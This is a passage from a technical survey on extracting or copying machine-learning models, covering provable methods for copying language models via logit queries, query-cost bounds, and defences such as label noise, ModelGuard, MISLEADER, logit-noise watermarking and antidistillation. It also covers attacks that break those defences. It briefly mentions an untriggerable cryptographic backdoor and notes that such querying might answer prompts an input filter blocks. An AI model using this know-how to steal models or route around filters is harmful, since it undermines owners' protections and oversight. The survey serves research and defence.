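Even an attacker who copied every weight correctly would be unable to trigger the backdoor. The model needs only a public key to check a signature, and making one takes a private key that the model doesn't contain. Shamir explains that, with the protective steps in place, anyone who found a real-valued input that passes the check could also forge an ordinary signature.

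## Can a whole language model be copied with a guarantee?

Theorists who want to copy everything a language model does usually treat it as a probability distribution over all sequences of T tokens and ignore its architecture. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and T = 20, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such sequences.

A copy succeeds if its distribution over whole sequences is within total variation distance ε of the target's. The two models' probabilities of producing any given kind of text, such as text that mentions a fox, then differ by at most ε.

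This goal is a form of fidelity measured on the target's own writing. If both models continue the opening of a text the target wrote, the expected distance between their continuations is at most 2ε. But the copy may be completely wrong on prompts the target would almost never write, which may include a customer's question about an obscure software error.

Nobody can list 10¹⁰⁰ probabilities, so every guarantee has to assume that the distribution has some simpler structure.

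### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* is an early kind of language model that is always in one of S hidden states. The current state sets the probabilities of the next token and of the next state. An observer sees only the tokens.

Suppose a model has two hidden states, and the tokens so far imply a 30% chance that it is in the first. The probability of any continuation is then 0.3 times its probability from the first state plus 0.7 times its probability from the second. In a matrix with one row for each prompt and one column for each continuation, every row is therefore a mixture of the same two rows. The number of independent rows is the matrix's *rank*, and a hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S. Theorists call any model with this property a *low-rank* model, whether or not it has hidden states.

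Random texts aren't enough to copy these models efficiently, because hidden Markov models can encode noisy parity. In *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) therefore let the learner choose a prompt and receive a random continuation, much as a chat service answers its customers. Their algorithms generalise Angluin's method for finite automata. If the service returns the exact probability of any continuation, the learner can copy every low-rank model in polynomial time. They prove this for a two-token vocabulary to keep the argument simple. If the service returns only sampled text, their proof needs an extra condition, which some hidden Markov models violate badly. They left open whether sampled text is always enough.

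Liu and Moitra (2024) proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that any low-rank language model can be copied with a guarantee. Their algorithm needs a number of queries and an amount of computation polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, T and 1/ε. The copy can then generate any number of texts without further queries.

The algorithm picks a few basis prompts of each length and writes other prompts' rows as weighted combinations of the basis prompts' rows. A bad basis magnifies errors. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.1) combine to give (0, 1) only with weights of −9.9 and 10, so a small error in either row becomes about ten times larger. Liu and Moitra use a *barycentric spanner*, a basis that can express the other rows with small weights, ideally no larger than 1 in absolute value.

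As the copy generates text, it keeps track of the current weights. After each new token, it re-expresses the result in terms of the basis prompts for the next length, and small errors can push that result outside the set of valid combinations. The obvious correction, moving to the nearest valid combination, can double the distance from the true distribution. Over 20 tokens, repeated doubling could multiply an error by about a million.

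Liu and Moitra avoid this by measuring how close two distributions p and q are with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). If the copy moves to the valid combination with the smallest divergence, it never gets further, by this measure, from any other valid combination. The true distribution is very nearly a valid combination, so errors add up from token to token instead of multiplying. However, the copy has to solve an optimisation problem for every token it writes.

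### Why probabilities are the wrong thing to tabulate

Modern language models don't have low rank in this sense. A good model continues "The recipe calls for" and "The defendant pleaded" with almost entirely different texts, so neither prompt's row helps to express the other's. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, observe that the likely continuations of sampled prompts hardly overlap. Nearly every new prompt therefore raises the rank.

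They give recall as an example of a task that logits describe far more compactly than probabilities do. Suppose a model reads 20 random bits and then repeats them, with occasional mistakes. Each of the 2²⁰ prompts has its own most likely continuation, and the matrix of probabilities has rank 2²⁰, or about a million. The matrix of logits has rank 20, because each bit of the prompt raises or lowers the logits at only one later position, and these effects are additive.

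In a *logit matrix*, each row is again a prompt. Each column pairs a continuation with a candidate for the token after it, and the entry is that candidate's logit. Scores determine logits only up to a shared constant, so Golowich and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit, which makes the logits at each position sum to 0.

The table shows part of the logit matrix of a toy model whose only tokens are "cat", "fox" and "dog". It covers three prompts and two continuations, the empty one and the word "fox".

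| Prompt | cat | fox | dog | cat, after "fox" | fox, after "fox" | dog, after "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat cat | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| dog dog | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| cat dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The third row is the average of the first two, so this matrix has rank 2. The probabilities don't follow the same pattern. After "cat dog", softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.665 and "fox" 0.090. A mixture of the first two prompts' probabilities that also gives "cat" 0.665 gives "fox" only 0.062.

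A model has *logit rank* d if none of its logit matrices has rank above d, however many prompts and continuations the matrix includes. If the toy model has logit rank 2, the third row must stay the average of the first two for every other continuation. An attacker could then work out the logits after "cat dog fox dog" from those after "cat cat fox dog" and "dog dog fox dog".

Carlini and colleagues exploited the small hidden dimension to recover final layers. That dimension guarantees low rank only for the columns with an empty continuation, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it for columns with longer continuations.

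### A memory of d numbers

When a model has logit rank d, each prompt's row is a weighted sum of d basis rows, so those d weights are enough to summarise the prompt. In the toy model, the weights are (1, 0) for "cat cat", (0, 1) for "dog dog" and (½, ½) for "cat dog".

Adding a token to the prompt changes these weights in a simple way. The row for "cat dog fox" is the same combination of the rows for "cat cat fox" and "dog dog fox" as before, and each of those is a combination of the basis rows for three-token prompts. The new weights are therefore a linear function of the old ones. Writing x_t for the weights after t tokens, we can describe the whole model by two rules:

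- draw the next token y_t from softmax(B_t x_{t−1});
- update the weights to x_t = A x_{t−1}, where A is a matrix that depends on y_t and on the position t.

This is called an *input-switched affine network* (ISAN) because each input token switches the network to a different matrix. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced ISANs in 2017 as language models that people could interpret more easily. Their version used the same matrices at every position.

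*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that a model can be written as an ISAN with a state of d numbers exactly when its logit matrices for each prompt length have rank at most d. The argument above shows that a low-rank model can be written as an ISAN. Conversely, in an ISAN, the logits after a prompt and a continuation are the state after the prompt multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the continuation. Since the state has d numbers, each logit matrix has at most d linearly independent rows.

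An ISAN has a small memory but can have a huge number of parameters. With a state of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the update matrices for a single position contain 1.6 trillion numbers, over a thousand times as many as the parameters in a one-billion-parameter model.

### Do real models come close?

Golowich and colleagues measured logit matrices for five open models with about one to seven billion parameters. One of them, Mamba, isn't a transformer. The prompts and continuations came from existing texts, including encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. The largest matrices covered about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with only 50 candidate tokens per continuation to save space.

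The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−α, with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above ½ for most of the matrices. When α is above ½, some fixed rank is enough to reach a chosen relative accuracy however large the matrix gets, whereas below ½ the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size. For OLMo-1b before any training, α was about 0.374, so training must create the low-rank structure.

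However, the margin above the threshold is small. Under the paper's bound, the relative error shrinks like r^(½−α) as the rank r grows. For OLMo-7b this is r^−0.036, so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million. The fixed rank may therefore exist but be far too large to use.

In the December paper, Golowich and colleagues measured the average error in the logits directly. They used the model OLMo2-1b to generate 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations of 1 to 20 tokens, then approximated its logit matrix with matrices of rank 5 to 500. The error fell roughly in proportion to d^−0.1, where d is the rank. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduced the error by only about 37%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times the rank.

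The errors were almost the same for parts of the matrix with half or a quarter of the entries. This suggests that the pattern would continue in the full matrix of all prompts and continuations, which is too large to compute.

### Answering one prompt by asking about others

Golowich and colleagues also tested whether the relations between rows are useful for generating text. They took 50 target prompts from Wikipedia and expressed each one's row as a weighted combination of the rows of other prompts. To choose the next token after a target prompt, they queried OLMo-1b on each of the other prompts, followed by the text generated so far. They then took the weighted sum of the resulting logits and sampled a token from its softmax. They generated five 15-token texts for each target this way.

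In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens among the other prompts to make them nonsense, and did the same to the continuations used to find the weights. The method still approximated OLMo-1b's true probabilities better than either an earlier checkpoint of the model or the model itself with a shortened context. Many of the generated texts clearly reflected the subject of the target prompt.

To find the weights, the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt followed by each of the fitting continuations, so the experiment does not show that an attacker can avoid querying that prompt. They found that models share many of these relations, so they expect that a different and perhaps weaker model could supply the weights, but they left this for future work. If it works, an attacker might get a model to answer a prompt that an input filter would block.

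### How the copying algorithm works

The October paper also contains a theorem for models with exact logit rank d. An attacker who can query the logits after any prompt can copy such a model with a number of queries that is polynomial in d, T, the vocabulary size V and 1/ε. The December paper extends this to models that have low logit rank only approximately, as long as the average error of the approximation is small enough. In outline, its algorithm works as follows:

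1. Have the target write many texts and use their openings as candidate prompts. Query the logits after each candidate followed by a few test continuations, and choose a basis for each prompt length that needs only small weights.
2. Have the target write fresh texts. For each one, find weights at every position that make the basis consistent on the test continuations.
3. Check the weights on new continuations taken from the fresh texts. If a prediction is clearly wrong, add that continuation to the test set and return to step 1. If all the predictions are good enough, stop.

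Step 3 can fail only about d times at each position, up to logarithmic factors, because each failure reveals a direction that the test continuations hadn't covered, and the space has only d dimensions.

Liu and Moitra could choose their continuations by sampling in advance, but this doesn't work with logits. Suppose two prompts give a pair of tokens the logits (20, 0) and (20, 10). The first token's probability is over 99.99% in both cases, so a modest number of samples from the two prompts look identical. But if a combination weights each row by 1/20, the logits become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the first token's probabilities become 73% and 62%. The attacker needs accurate logits even for continuations that almost never occur, and can't tell beforehand which of them will matter.

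The method of correcting errors also has to change. With logits, the valid combinations must pass through softmax to become probabilities, so finding the one with the smallest KL divergence is no longer a convex problem that an attacker can solve efficiently. Updating the weights from token to token could make them grow exponentially, so Golowich and colleagues instead solve for the weights at all positions at once, limiting each to at most 2 in absolute value. This is a *linear programme*, a standard type of problem that can be solved quickly. The finished copy solves one for every token it generates.

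The theorem is consistent with the hardness results in the last section. If a model's final token is a pseudorandom function of the earlier ones, the model must have a very high logit rank, since otherwise this algorithm would predict the function. A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from random texts, because rank 2 is enough to encode noisy parity.

### The gap between the theorem and OLMo

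The proof requires the average error in the logits to be below about d^−9.5, even before it accounts for the text length and the vocabulary. The measured error falls like d^−0.1. The table compares the two rates.

| Rank d | Measured rate, d^−0.1 | Required rate, d^−9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 0.68 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 500 | 0.54 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

A higher rank makes the mismatch worse, because the allowed error shrinks much faster than the actual error. With the remaining factors included, the error has to be below roughly 1/(T³¹ d^9.5 V⁴). For texts of T = 20 tokens, rank d = 500 and a vocabulary of V = 100,000, that limit is about 10⁻⁸⁶, which is far smaller than the rounding errors in the target's arithmetic.

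The bound on the number of queries is just as impractical. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is T¹³ d⁴ V/ε⁴. (The printed theorem has V⁴, but the calculation in the proof gives V.) For the same values and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10³⁶ queries.

Both figures are worst-case bounds, and a better proof could lower them a lot. Golowich and colleagues don't know whether the required accuracy has to depend on the rank. Removing that dependence would help, but the measured error would still fall too slowly as the rank grows. Reducing the error tenfold requires a rank ten billion times larger, and the number of queries grows with the fourth power of the rank.

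They describe their result as the first such guarantee for a model that plausibly captures modern language models. The claim seems fair in comparison with hidden Markov models, since logit matrices reflect something real about trained models. But the theorem doesn't apply to OLMo2-1b, the model they measured, and it gives no reason to think anyone could copy a commercial model this way.

They ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable English, including a story about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The copy had clearly learned the style of the stories, but a few sample sentences can't show how close its probabilities were to the target's. Success on such a simple model is also weak evidence that the algorithm would work on larger ones.

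### When the service returns only text

The attacker also needs the logits of the whole vocabulary after arbitrary prefixes. In step 1, for instance, the attacker joins the opening of one text to a piece of another, often with an unrelated token in between. The service has to continue from exactly that point, even in the middle of a nonsensical sentence. Few services now return token probabilities, so it matters whether sampled text could replace them.

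Repeated sampling can in principle copy a whole language model with a guarantee, but unlikely tokens rarely appear in the samples. If the centred logits lie between −λ and λ, the rarest token can have a probability as low as e^(−2λ)/V. According to Golowich and colleagues, estimating all the logits after one prompt to within ε takes on the order of e^(2λ) V/ε² samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For λ = 10, V = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples for a single prompt.

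Some services let customers set the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 10 would shrink the logits in this example to between −1 and 1, which makes rare tokens appear much more often. The attacker then has to estimate the smaller logits ten times more precisely, but still needs fewer samples overall, about 7 billion per prompt. If the service allows such a high temperature, the whole attack would be polynomial again.

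In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can copy models of low logit rank from text sampled at a fixed temperature without this exponential growth. They also gave a reason to expect difficulty. Scaling up a model's final logits makes its last token almost certain, so sampling it reveals only a hard label. A sufficiently accurate method for sampled text would therefore also learn, from hard labels alone, any function that adds up a few weighted parities and reports whether the total is positive. Whether an efficient algorithm can do that appears to be an open question in learning theory.

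## Can a useful prediction API resist extraction?

A short argument suggests that a useful prediction API can't resist extraction. A useful API answers most natural inputs correctly, so anyone who sends it natural inputs and stores the answers gets a set of mostly correct labelled examples. The owner trained an accurate model on examples of this kind, so some training program can learn from them. An attacker can run a similar program on the stored examples and get an accurate copy. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues have the same idea in mind when they call copying inevitable for an attacker with unlimited queries.

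It isn't obvious that defences can prevent extraction. The owner can alter the answers, but they must stay useful to honest customers, and an attacker can sign up as one.

### What the attacker still has to pay for

The target's answers are good substitutes for true labels, as the ImageNet experiment showed. If the target is 95% accurate and the copy agrees with it on 97% of natural inputs, the copy is at least 92% accurate.

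The attacker also needs natural inputs, and the owner may have the only large collection of them. A hospital's scans, for example, aren't on the open web. Attackers who had to generate their own images needed 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Even with the right inputs, the argument guarantees success only if the attacker gets about as many answers as the owner had training examples. For the classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs, that means a billion queries, or $100,000 at Amazon's 2019 price. Attackers often need far fewer. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) rebuilt text classifiers based on the language models GPT, BERT and XLNet with similar accuracy, using only 5% as many queries as the original had training examples. But this result is experimental. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' definition of stealing requires the attacker to succeed with fewer queries than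 the owner had examples, and the argument doesn't guarantee that.

The attacker also has to pay for the computing power to do a training run, and probably several failed ones first. Very few organisations could afford that for the largest language models.

The owner may also have trained the model on more information than the service gives out. Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans, biopsy results and radiologists' outlines of each tumour, but the service only answers "refer" or "don't refer". An attacker gets only one bit per scan, so her training program may need many more scans than the hospital's did, or may not work at all. The owner's success at training is also no evidence that an attacker could learn behaviour programmed by hand, such as a function with a secret key.

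The argument proves only that an attacker with similar inputs, a similar training signal and enough money can train a model with task accuracy close to the service's own, and that her copy will have high fidelity on natural inputs if both models are accurate. It doesn't show that copying is cheap. It also doesn't establish functional equivalence, because natural inputs may never trigger the target's rarest behaviour. Defences could therefore still help by making copying more expensive, as long as honest customers don't pay most of the added cost.

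### Flipping labels at random

The simplest defence for a two-class model is to return the wrong label with some probability ρ (rho), decided afresh for every query. The attacker can respond by sending each input k times and taking the majority answer. By Hoeffding's bound, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−k(1 − 2ρ)²/2).

At a flip rate of 10%, this bound is exp(−0.32k), which drops below 1 in 10,000 at k = 29. The bound is conservative, and by exact calculation 13 repeats are enough. Even with 29 repeats, the attack that copied a 64-feature linear classifier with 900 hard labels would need only 26,100 queries, and its cost would rise from $0.09 to $2.61.

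Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general version. If a learner that constructs its own inputs needs q queries and fails with probability at most δ, an attacker facing random flips needs at most

(8 / (1 − 2ρ)²) · q · ln(q/δ)

queries and fails with probability at most 2δ. The noise therefore adds only a logarithmic factor for any fixed ρ. The number in front does grow quickly as ρ approaches one half, from 12.5 at a flip rate of 10% to 200 at 40% and 20,000 at 49%, but nobody would pay for a service that is wrong 49% of the time.

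They also tested a flip rate of 40% on the 64-feature classifier. The attack used an algorithm designed for noisy answers, which splits a problem with d dimensions into d − 1 smaller ones and combines the results. It took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65, about 40 times as much as the $0.09 attack without noise. That attack used a different algorithm, which may account for some of the increase. Repeating each of its 900 queries to overcome the noise would have cost about $41, since by Hoeffding's bound each would need 461 repeats.

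Flipping answers hurts honest customers far more than the attacker. A service that is 95% accurate drops to 86% at a flip rate of 10% and to 59% at 40%, which would ruin the product while adding only $3.56 to the attacker's bill.

### Noise that repetition can't remove

The owner can use a keyed pseudorandom function of the input to decide whether to flip the label. The same input then always gets the same answer, right or wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and taking a majority vote.

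But the attacker can vary the input instead. For a halfspace through the origin, multiplying every feature by 1.01 never changes the true label, but the service treats the result as a new input and decides afresh whether to flip its label. She can send 29 slightly different multiples of one input and take the majority as before. With other models, small random changes also work as long as the input isn't too close to the boundary. The owner could flip the labels of whole neighbourhoods together, but then every customer in such a neighbourhood gets a wrong answer, and the attacker can find the neighbourhood and copy or correct it.

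An attacker who never sends the same input twice can't distinguish fixed noise from fresh noise, so fixing the noise doesn't hinder her any further. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a bound for learners of this kind that learn a halfspace by choosing queries from a stream of random inputs. Noise multiplies the number of labels they need by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the flip rate. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

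Because the flips are pseudorandom, fixed noise with a flip rate of 10% limits a copy's fidelity to about 90%, measured against the service's actual answers. The copy may still match the underlying model almost perfectly, in which case it gives better answers than paying customers receive.

### Noise where the attacker looks

In 2014, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published a more selective defence, which adds noise mainly near the boundary. The owner trains a distribution of accurate halfspaces, and the service draws a new one to answer each query. The halfspaces agree on points far from the boundary, so labels there are reliable, but they disagree close to it, where labels are nearly random. The researchers reported no notable loss of accuracy for honest customers.

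Active learners spend most of their queries close to the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the flip rate averaged about one half on the inputs their noise-tolerant attack constructed. A majority vote can't recover labels flipped at that rate, and the best query-constructing attacks they tried failed.

A much cruder attack worked. The attacker sends inputs drawn evenly from all directions, multiplies each one by its label (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. Multiplying by the label reverses the negative inputs, so they lean towards the target's weight vector as the positive ones do, and the sum points roughly along it. Noise near the boundary does little harm because inputs there are almost perpendicular to the weight vector and barely affect the sum's direction.

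This attack is passive, so it needs many queries. About 10,000 queries, or $1, brought the copy's weight vector to within roughly 0.1 of the target's, where the two models disagree on about 3% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. Getting within 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or $1,000. Both counts come from running the attack with a much smaller constant than its proof requires. Without the defence, fewer than 900 queries would have achieved the second result, so the defence made a precise copy over 10,000 times more expensive, but a rough copy still cost only about $1.

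Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" and that owners may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. One broken defence can't establish that in general, but it fits the learnability argument well. The noise removed the advantage of choosing queries, but the attacker could still learn the model with as many queries as learning from random examples ordinarily takes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still consider input-dependent noise the most promising direction for defences.

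### Trading usefulness for protection

A service that returned pure noise would be impossible to copy but useless, so a defence should be judged by both how well it prevents copying and how much it degrades the answers. Wang and colleagues measure both in a framework they call "model privacy", which mostly concerns models that output a number. *Utility loss* is the average squared difference between the altered answers and the true ones on an honest customer's queries. *Privacy level* is the copy's expected squared error after n queries, if the attacker uses the best available method and the target is the hardest model in its class to copy. They compare defences only at equal utility loss. They also assume that attackers and honest customers draw their inputs from the same distribution, so the owner can't treat the two differently.

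The table applies their results to a function with one input and a limited slope. The utility loss is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 per answer. Each entry is the copy's squared error, ignoring constants.

| What the owner adds to the answers | 1,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Independent noise | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise with long-lasting correlation | 5.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
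| Always 0.1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

Independent noise is a weak defence because its errors cancel when the attacker averages neighbouring answers. In the third row, the correlation between the noise in two answers falls slowly and is still about one half when the answers are a thousand queries apart. Errors that point the same way don't cancel, so making a thousand times as many queries only halves the copy's error.

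The last row assumes that the attacker predicts each output by averaging the answers to the most similar queries. Wang and colleagues prove that against this attacker, no defence with the same utility loss can beat the constant by more than a fixed factor. But the copy is wrong by 0.1 everywhere because the service is, so the attacker gets the same product that customers are paying for. If she knows a single true value, she can work out the 0.1 error and subtract it, which makes her copy more accurate than the service.

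To do more damage to the copy than to the service, the owner has to exploit the attacker's method. Suppose the target is a low-degree polynomial and the attacker fits polynomials, using a standard formula to choose the degree. A defence called Order Disguise adds errors that follow a polynomial of much higher degree. These errors are small at the queried points, but they make the formula give too high a degree, so the attacker fits the errors as well as the target and the resulting curve is badly wrong on some other inputs. For 1,000 Gaussian inputs, the theorem behind the defence allows a misleading degree of about 28. The copy's error can then be up to the order of 28², or nearly 800, times the utility loss.

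This is why Wang and colleagues recommend perturbations that depend on the queries. Independent noise doesn't depend on what the attacker asks, while Order Disguise computes its errors from the attacker's queries and pushes the fit in the direction where it is most fragile. But it needs the whole list of queries before answering the first, and must know how the attacker will process the answers. An attacker who did not fit high-degree polynomials would probably avoid most of the damage.

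The attacker can also make correlated noise a weaker defense by sending queries one at a time and insisting on immediate answers. The owner then has to correlate the errors by order of arrival, which hinders the attacker less than giving similar inputs similar errors would.

### Blurring the scores but keeping the label

The owner of a classifier can also alter the scores without changing which class comes first. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) does this, allowing each answer's scores to change by up to 1.0 in total. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 could become 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11.

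The stronger of their two versions groups similar score vectors together. For each class, the service keeps an ordered list of vectors and answers a query with the first one that is close enough to the true scores. If none is close enough, it returns the true scores and adds them to the end of the list. Many different predictions therefore get the same answer, and repeating the queries cannot separate them. If the service instead returned the nearest vector, an answer could change when a new vector joined the list, and the attacker could infer from the change that the true scores lay near the border between two groups.

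Tang and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who know how it works. Their attack applies the defence to many possible score vectors and averages those that would have produced the observed answer. It almost completely cancelled some earlier defences. One of these, MAD, limited copies of an object classifier to 66.20% accuracy when the attacker used the scores unchanged. With the new attack, the copies reached 82.80%, compared with 83.00% when there was no defence.

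The next table shows the accuracy of the best copy that any of their attacks produced.

| Data | Target | Copy, no defence | Copy, ModelGuard | Copy, hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.67% | 83.00% | 75.17% | 75.81% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 82.19% | 71.28% | 55.56% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 59.74% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 85.36% | 86.16% |

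ModelGuard protects about as well as hiding the scores, and it can't do much better because it never changes the top-ranked class. An attacker who trained on that class alone got a copy with 72.47% accuracy on Caltech256, with or without ModelGuard. The defence is valuable where scores help the attacker a lot. On bird images, it cut the best copy's fidelity from 79.67% to 59.27%, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker lost less than three points. ModelGuard should also hinder attackers who solve equations for a simple model's weights.

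Honest customers still get the service's full accuracy, but they can no longer trust its confidence values. This wouldn't matter to someone sorting holiday photographs, but it would be a serious problem for a clinic that sends every diagnosis below 90% confidence to a doctor.

Tang and colleagues chose to alter the API's answers because watching for suspicious query patterns fails if attackers send ordinary-looking inputs or split their queries across several accounts.

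### A model trained to be hard to imitate

Some earlier defences relied on attackers sending unusual inputs. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) designed *MISLEADER* to work without this assumption. It replaces the target with three new models of different designs and returns their average scores. Each new model is trained against a simulated attacker to match the original target on ordinary images while making the attacker's copy fit badly on cropped, flipped and recoloured ones.

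The CIFAR-10 service's reported accuracy rose from 94.91% to 95.46% with the defense, probably because averaging several models tends to help. But the owner has to train three extra models and run all of them for every query.

The main test used the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues, with 20 million queries and full scores. MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of one type of copy from 87.36% to 40.70%. Against a different data-free attack that uses only hard labels, it reduced accuracy from 84.67% to 71.04%. The second result is the better measure of protection because an attacker who noticed that the scores were misleading could ignore them.

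Even 71% may make the defence look stronger than it is. Both attacks generate their own images, and the service can freely distort its outputs on those. On natural images its labels are over 95% correct, and an attacker who has such images can train on those labels as if people had provided them. Cheng and colleagues tested an attacker with natural images and report that MISLEADER beat other defences, often by more than five points, but those defences were weak, so the result doesn't show that MISLEADER stops the attack. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. MISLEADER seems most useful for an owner whose customers' inputs are hard to obtain, and it mainly hinders attackers who want a copy that is accurate on the task.

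### Hiding the size of a language model

Some defences protect a single fact about a model. An attacker can work out a language model's hidden dimension from its logits, as the attacks on final layers showed. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) try to conceal this dimension by adding noise to the logits.

Several obvious kinds of noise failed. Adding the same list of numbers to every logit vector hardly changes the rank of the matrix they form. Fresh random noise worked until the attacker repeated each prompt about 40 times and averaged the answers. Multiplying each logit by a random factor made the text much worse and didn't hide the dimension. The oddest failure was noise sorted into the same order as the logits to preserve the ranking of tokens. The sorted noise alone revealed the hidden dimension, which is consistent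 with Finlayson and colleagues' finding that rankings are enough to approximate the final layer.

The proposed defense adds noise that a keyed pseudorandom function computes from the model's hidden state. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated queries doesn't remove it, and different prompts get unrelated noise. If the function used the last few tokens of the prompt instead of the hidden state, an attacker could end all her prompts with the same tokens and get the same noise every time. Before adding the noise, the service also passes the scaled logits through ln(1 + exp(x)), which compresses the low ones and helps preserve the order of the high ones.

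On Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, this combination withstood every attack Boyle and colleagues tried. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 57.78% to 56.55%. But the total variation distance between the original and altered next-token probabilities was 0.50, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, so customers who use the probabilities would get badly distorted numbers. Boyle and colleagues also checked the quality of the model's writing, but at a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always picks the most probable token, so the distortion would hardly affect the results. Noise without the compression step changed the probabilities much less, by 0.14, but lowered MMLU accuracy further, to 55.28%.

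The defence conceals only the hidden dimension and, with it, the final layer. It doesn't stop someone from training a student model on the model's output text. Showing only a few top-ranked tokens already blocks the known attacks that use rankings, and Boyle and colleagues note that the major providers have removed the features that the original logit attack used. The defence is therefore mainly for services that want to keep offering full logits.

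### Text that makes poor training data

Distillation is the more pressing threat to commercial language models. Student models learn especially well from *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working some models write before their final answer. *Antidistillation* methods alter these traces so that people can still use them but student models learn less from them.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks each token. The owner keeps a *proxy student*, a smaller model that stands in for the attacker's. For every candidate token, the method estimates how much worse the proxy would do on some task if it learned to favour that token. The service multiplies this estimate by a strength λ, adds it to the token's log-probability and samples as usual. At λ = 0, sampling is unchanged. As λ grows, the teacher tends to choose tokens that are still plausible but would make the proxy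 worse at the task.

According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the teacher and the student both got worse as λ increased, but the student got worse faster. At the same teacher performance, students also did much worse than when the owner degraded the text by raising the temperature. This defense is better than random label flips, which hurt honest customers more than the attacker, but customers still get lower-quality answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that measuring the teacher's accuracy underestimates this loss of quality, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be too garbled to use.

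Others edit the trace after the model has written it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that its rewritten traces reduced students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Swapping 30 individual tokens per trace had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the few passages that influence a student most, partly to keep the trace coherent and partly so that an attacker won't notice the changes and throw the trace away.

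These results assume that the attacker only trains on the traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests students that also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards good results. It concludes that the defenses then break easily. The tests of *Antidistillation Sampling* used three strengths of λ, a student with half a billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion, so they don't settle what would happen with the largest models. The conclusion is still plausible because, if the reward depends on correct final answers, the student can unlearn bad habits from the traces without further help from the teacher. The attacker does have to pay for the extra training.

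Antidistillation tries to make the student less capable by degrading the training signal, which is one of the weaker points in the learnability argument. It can't remove the signal completely, because the final answers have to stay correct for honest customers. An attacker can therefore discard the working and train on the answers alone.
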